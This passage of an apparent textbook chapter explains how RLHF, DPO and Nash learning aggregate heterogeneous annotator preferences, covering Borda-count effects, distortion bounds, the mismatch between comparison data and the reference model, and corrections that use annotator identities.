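The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score. Actual reward models can't score every response freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with fixed features can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

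Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO follows the Borda count too, and that this can favour responses nobody strongly likes. In their example, three equally large groups of users value summaries as follows:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
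| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest win rate. The lead is tiny, and so is its effect on a policy that stays close to its reference model. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, DPO would raise the odds of a medium summary over a short one by only 14%. The larger error is that the best policy for average value would raise the odds of a short summary over a medium one 28-fold. (The win rates and odds are original calculations.)

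The Borda count also depends on which responses developers include. In another example, two groups disagree about two responses, and raising a third response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number included in the data can affect how the reward model ranks unrelated answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, although someone has to define what counts as close.

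Shirali and colleagues estimated how groups of Americans value the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the comparisons from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. These percentages may not carry over to reward models, because the answers are fixed survey options rather than chatbot responses and the estimated values depend on an assumed model of choice.

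### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average value a policy can lose in this way. Each user values each response between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y_1) - u(y_2))\big)$$

Here $u$ is the user's value, and $\eta$ sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. (The paper calls it $\beta$, which stands for the KL coefficient elsewhere in this text.) The distortion of a training method is the worst case, over all possible populations of users, of the ratio

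$$\frac{\text{average value under the best policy}}{\text{average value under the trained policy}}$$

with unlimited comparisons. Dividing the gains in the example of the 100 people by 5 puts them on the required scale, with $\eta = 5$ in the second row and 25 in the third. In the third row, a policy that always gives A has an average value of 0.12 and one that always gives B has 0.4. The ratio is 3.3, so a method that picks A there has a distortion of at least 3.3.

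These are the bounds for large $\eta$:

| Method | No KL limit | Limited KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least $\eta/2$ | at least $\eta/2$ |
| Nash learning | $\eta/2$ | $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at least $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

Even the best method loses some average value because different populations can produce identical comparisons. Suppose people choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, so $\eta$ is 4.6. Suppose also that 18.7% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every pair then splits 50–50 (an original calculation based on the paper's proof). The first response has 2.3 times the average value of the others, but nobody could identify it from anonymous comparisons.

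Nash learning matches this limit because its policy wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average value. The researchers bound the S-shaped logistic curve with straight lines, which turns the win rate into a statement about average values:

$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

At $\eta = 4.6$ the bound is 2.34, so the policy achieves at least 43% of the best possible average value. The proof for RLHF uses the straight-line bound twice, which squares the 2.34 and gives a bound of about 5.5. Without a KL limit, RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda count.

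### How a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

RLHF's exponential bound comes from a mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the policy can give. The following numbers illustrate the proof with $\eta = 10$ (original calculations):

| Response | Value to 99.98% of users | Value to 0.02% of users | Average value | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
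| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

Suppose most users prefer response A to response B, but nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against a third response, C. B then scores slightly higher than A, because the few users who favour B are certain that it is better than C. If the reference model almost never gives C, a KL limit prevents the policy from switching to C, so it has to choose between A and B. With a loose enough limit, RLHF gives B nearly all the time, although A's average utility is 500 times B's. Nash learning avoids this error because it compares A and B directly.

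The example depends on an extreme imbalance, because A would score higher if more than about 1 in 21,000 of its comparisons were against B. The researchers also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently. They warn that this could affect Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to pooled votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

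### The 2026 reply

Gölz and colleagues did not determine how badly RLHF can do when annotators compare responses drawn from the reference model itself. Haghtalab returned to this case with other co-authors in 2026. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch and not to RLHF as such. They keep the assumption that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model but change two others:

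| Assumption | 2025 paper | 2026 reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scores | used as fitted | clipped to a limited range |
| Comparison data and reference model | can differ by any amount | differ by at most a factor of $e^B$ in how often they produce a response |

Over a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion then grows roughly in proportion to $\eta B$. If a response is 1,000 times as common in the comparison data as in the reference model's output, $B$ is at least 6.9. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order $\eta$, which is optimal up to a constant factor. A mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

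The two results are compatible. Nash learning's guarantee holds whichever responses annotators compare, while RLHF needs comparison data that resemble the reference model's output. Developers come close to meeting this condition when they collect comparisons of their own model's responses, but may not when they reuse public comparisons of other models' responses.

Some users can do badly even when the average outcome is good. With gains of 1 and 5, Nash learning always gives B, so the 60 people who prefer A gain nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee applies to the population as a whole but not to subgroups. The paper examines whether a policy could meet the same guarantee for several overlapping groups at once by using information a chat service has about each user, such as custom instructions and saved memories.

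### What annotator identities add

Anonymous comparisons can't determine which response has the highest average value, but records of who made each choice can help. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons, everyone might value A 0.39 points more than B, or 60% of people might value A 5 points more while 40% value B 25 points more. A has the higher average value in the first population, and B does in the second. If each person compared A and B twice, with independent errors, 36% would choose A both times in the first population and 59% would in the second (original calculations).

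Shirali and colleagues use this idea to correct DPO. They collect two comparisons from each annotator, on different prompts if necessary, and train a model to predict how often one person would make both choices. From this they estimate how much people's values vary, and they add a term for the variance $V$ to DPO's predicted win rate:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

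where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in value between the two responses and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In a small simulation, DPO favoured a compromise response and the corrected version favoured those with the highest average value. The approximation is rough when people disagree strongly. With gains of 1 and 5, the true share of choices for A is 44%. The uncorrected formula gives 20% and the corrected one 61%.

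An exact method exists if the groups are equally large, one representative of every group judges every pair, and everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model. It trains only on pairs where all the representatives agree. Suppose one group gains 1 point from A over B, and the other gains 5 from B over A. Both representatives choose A 0.5% of the time, and both choose B 26.7% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these two rates is −4, which is the sum of the groups' gains from A (1 and −5). The representatives disagree the other 73% of the time, and the method discards those answers. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no DPO-style loss of this kind can use the disagreements and still guarantee finding the best policy.

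The exact method was tested by training Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's comparisons, relabelled by three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average value rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a DPO policy. However, the simulation repeated each question until all three groups agreed, so the improved models used many more judgements than the baselines.

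Developers can avoid discarding data by fitting a reward model for each group, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the comparisons for DPO. Reward features fitted per user could provide these scores with fewer resources than separate models. But groups that answer more consistently would get larger scores and so have more weight in the average.

Developers may also want something other than the highest average. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 points to everyone and another worth 3 points to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2 points, but a developer who values equality would choose the first. One comparison per person can't support that choice, because the win rate is 50% both when everyone is indifferent and when people are evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two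 comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart.
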